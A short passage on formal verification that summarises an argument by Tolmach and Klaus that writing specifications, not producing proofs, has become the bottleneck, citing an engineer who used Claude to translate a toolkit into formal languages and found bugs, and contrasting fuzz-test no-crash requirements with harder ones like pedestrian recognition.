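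Requirements remain hard to write even as proofs become easier to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude translate a software toolkit into formal languages and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. They think specification and modelling have become the bottleneck.

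The fuzz tests supplied a starting point for the 123 libraries, and the requirement that a program must not crash applies to almost any code. There is no similar ready-made requirement for recognising a pedestrian.
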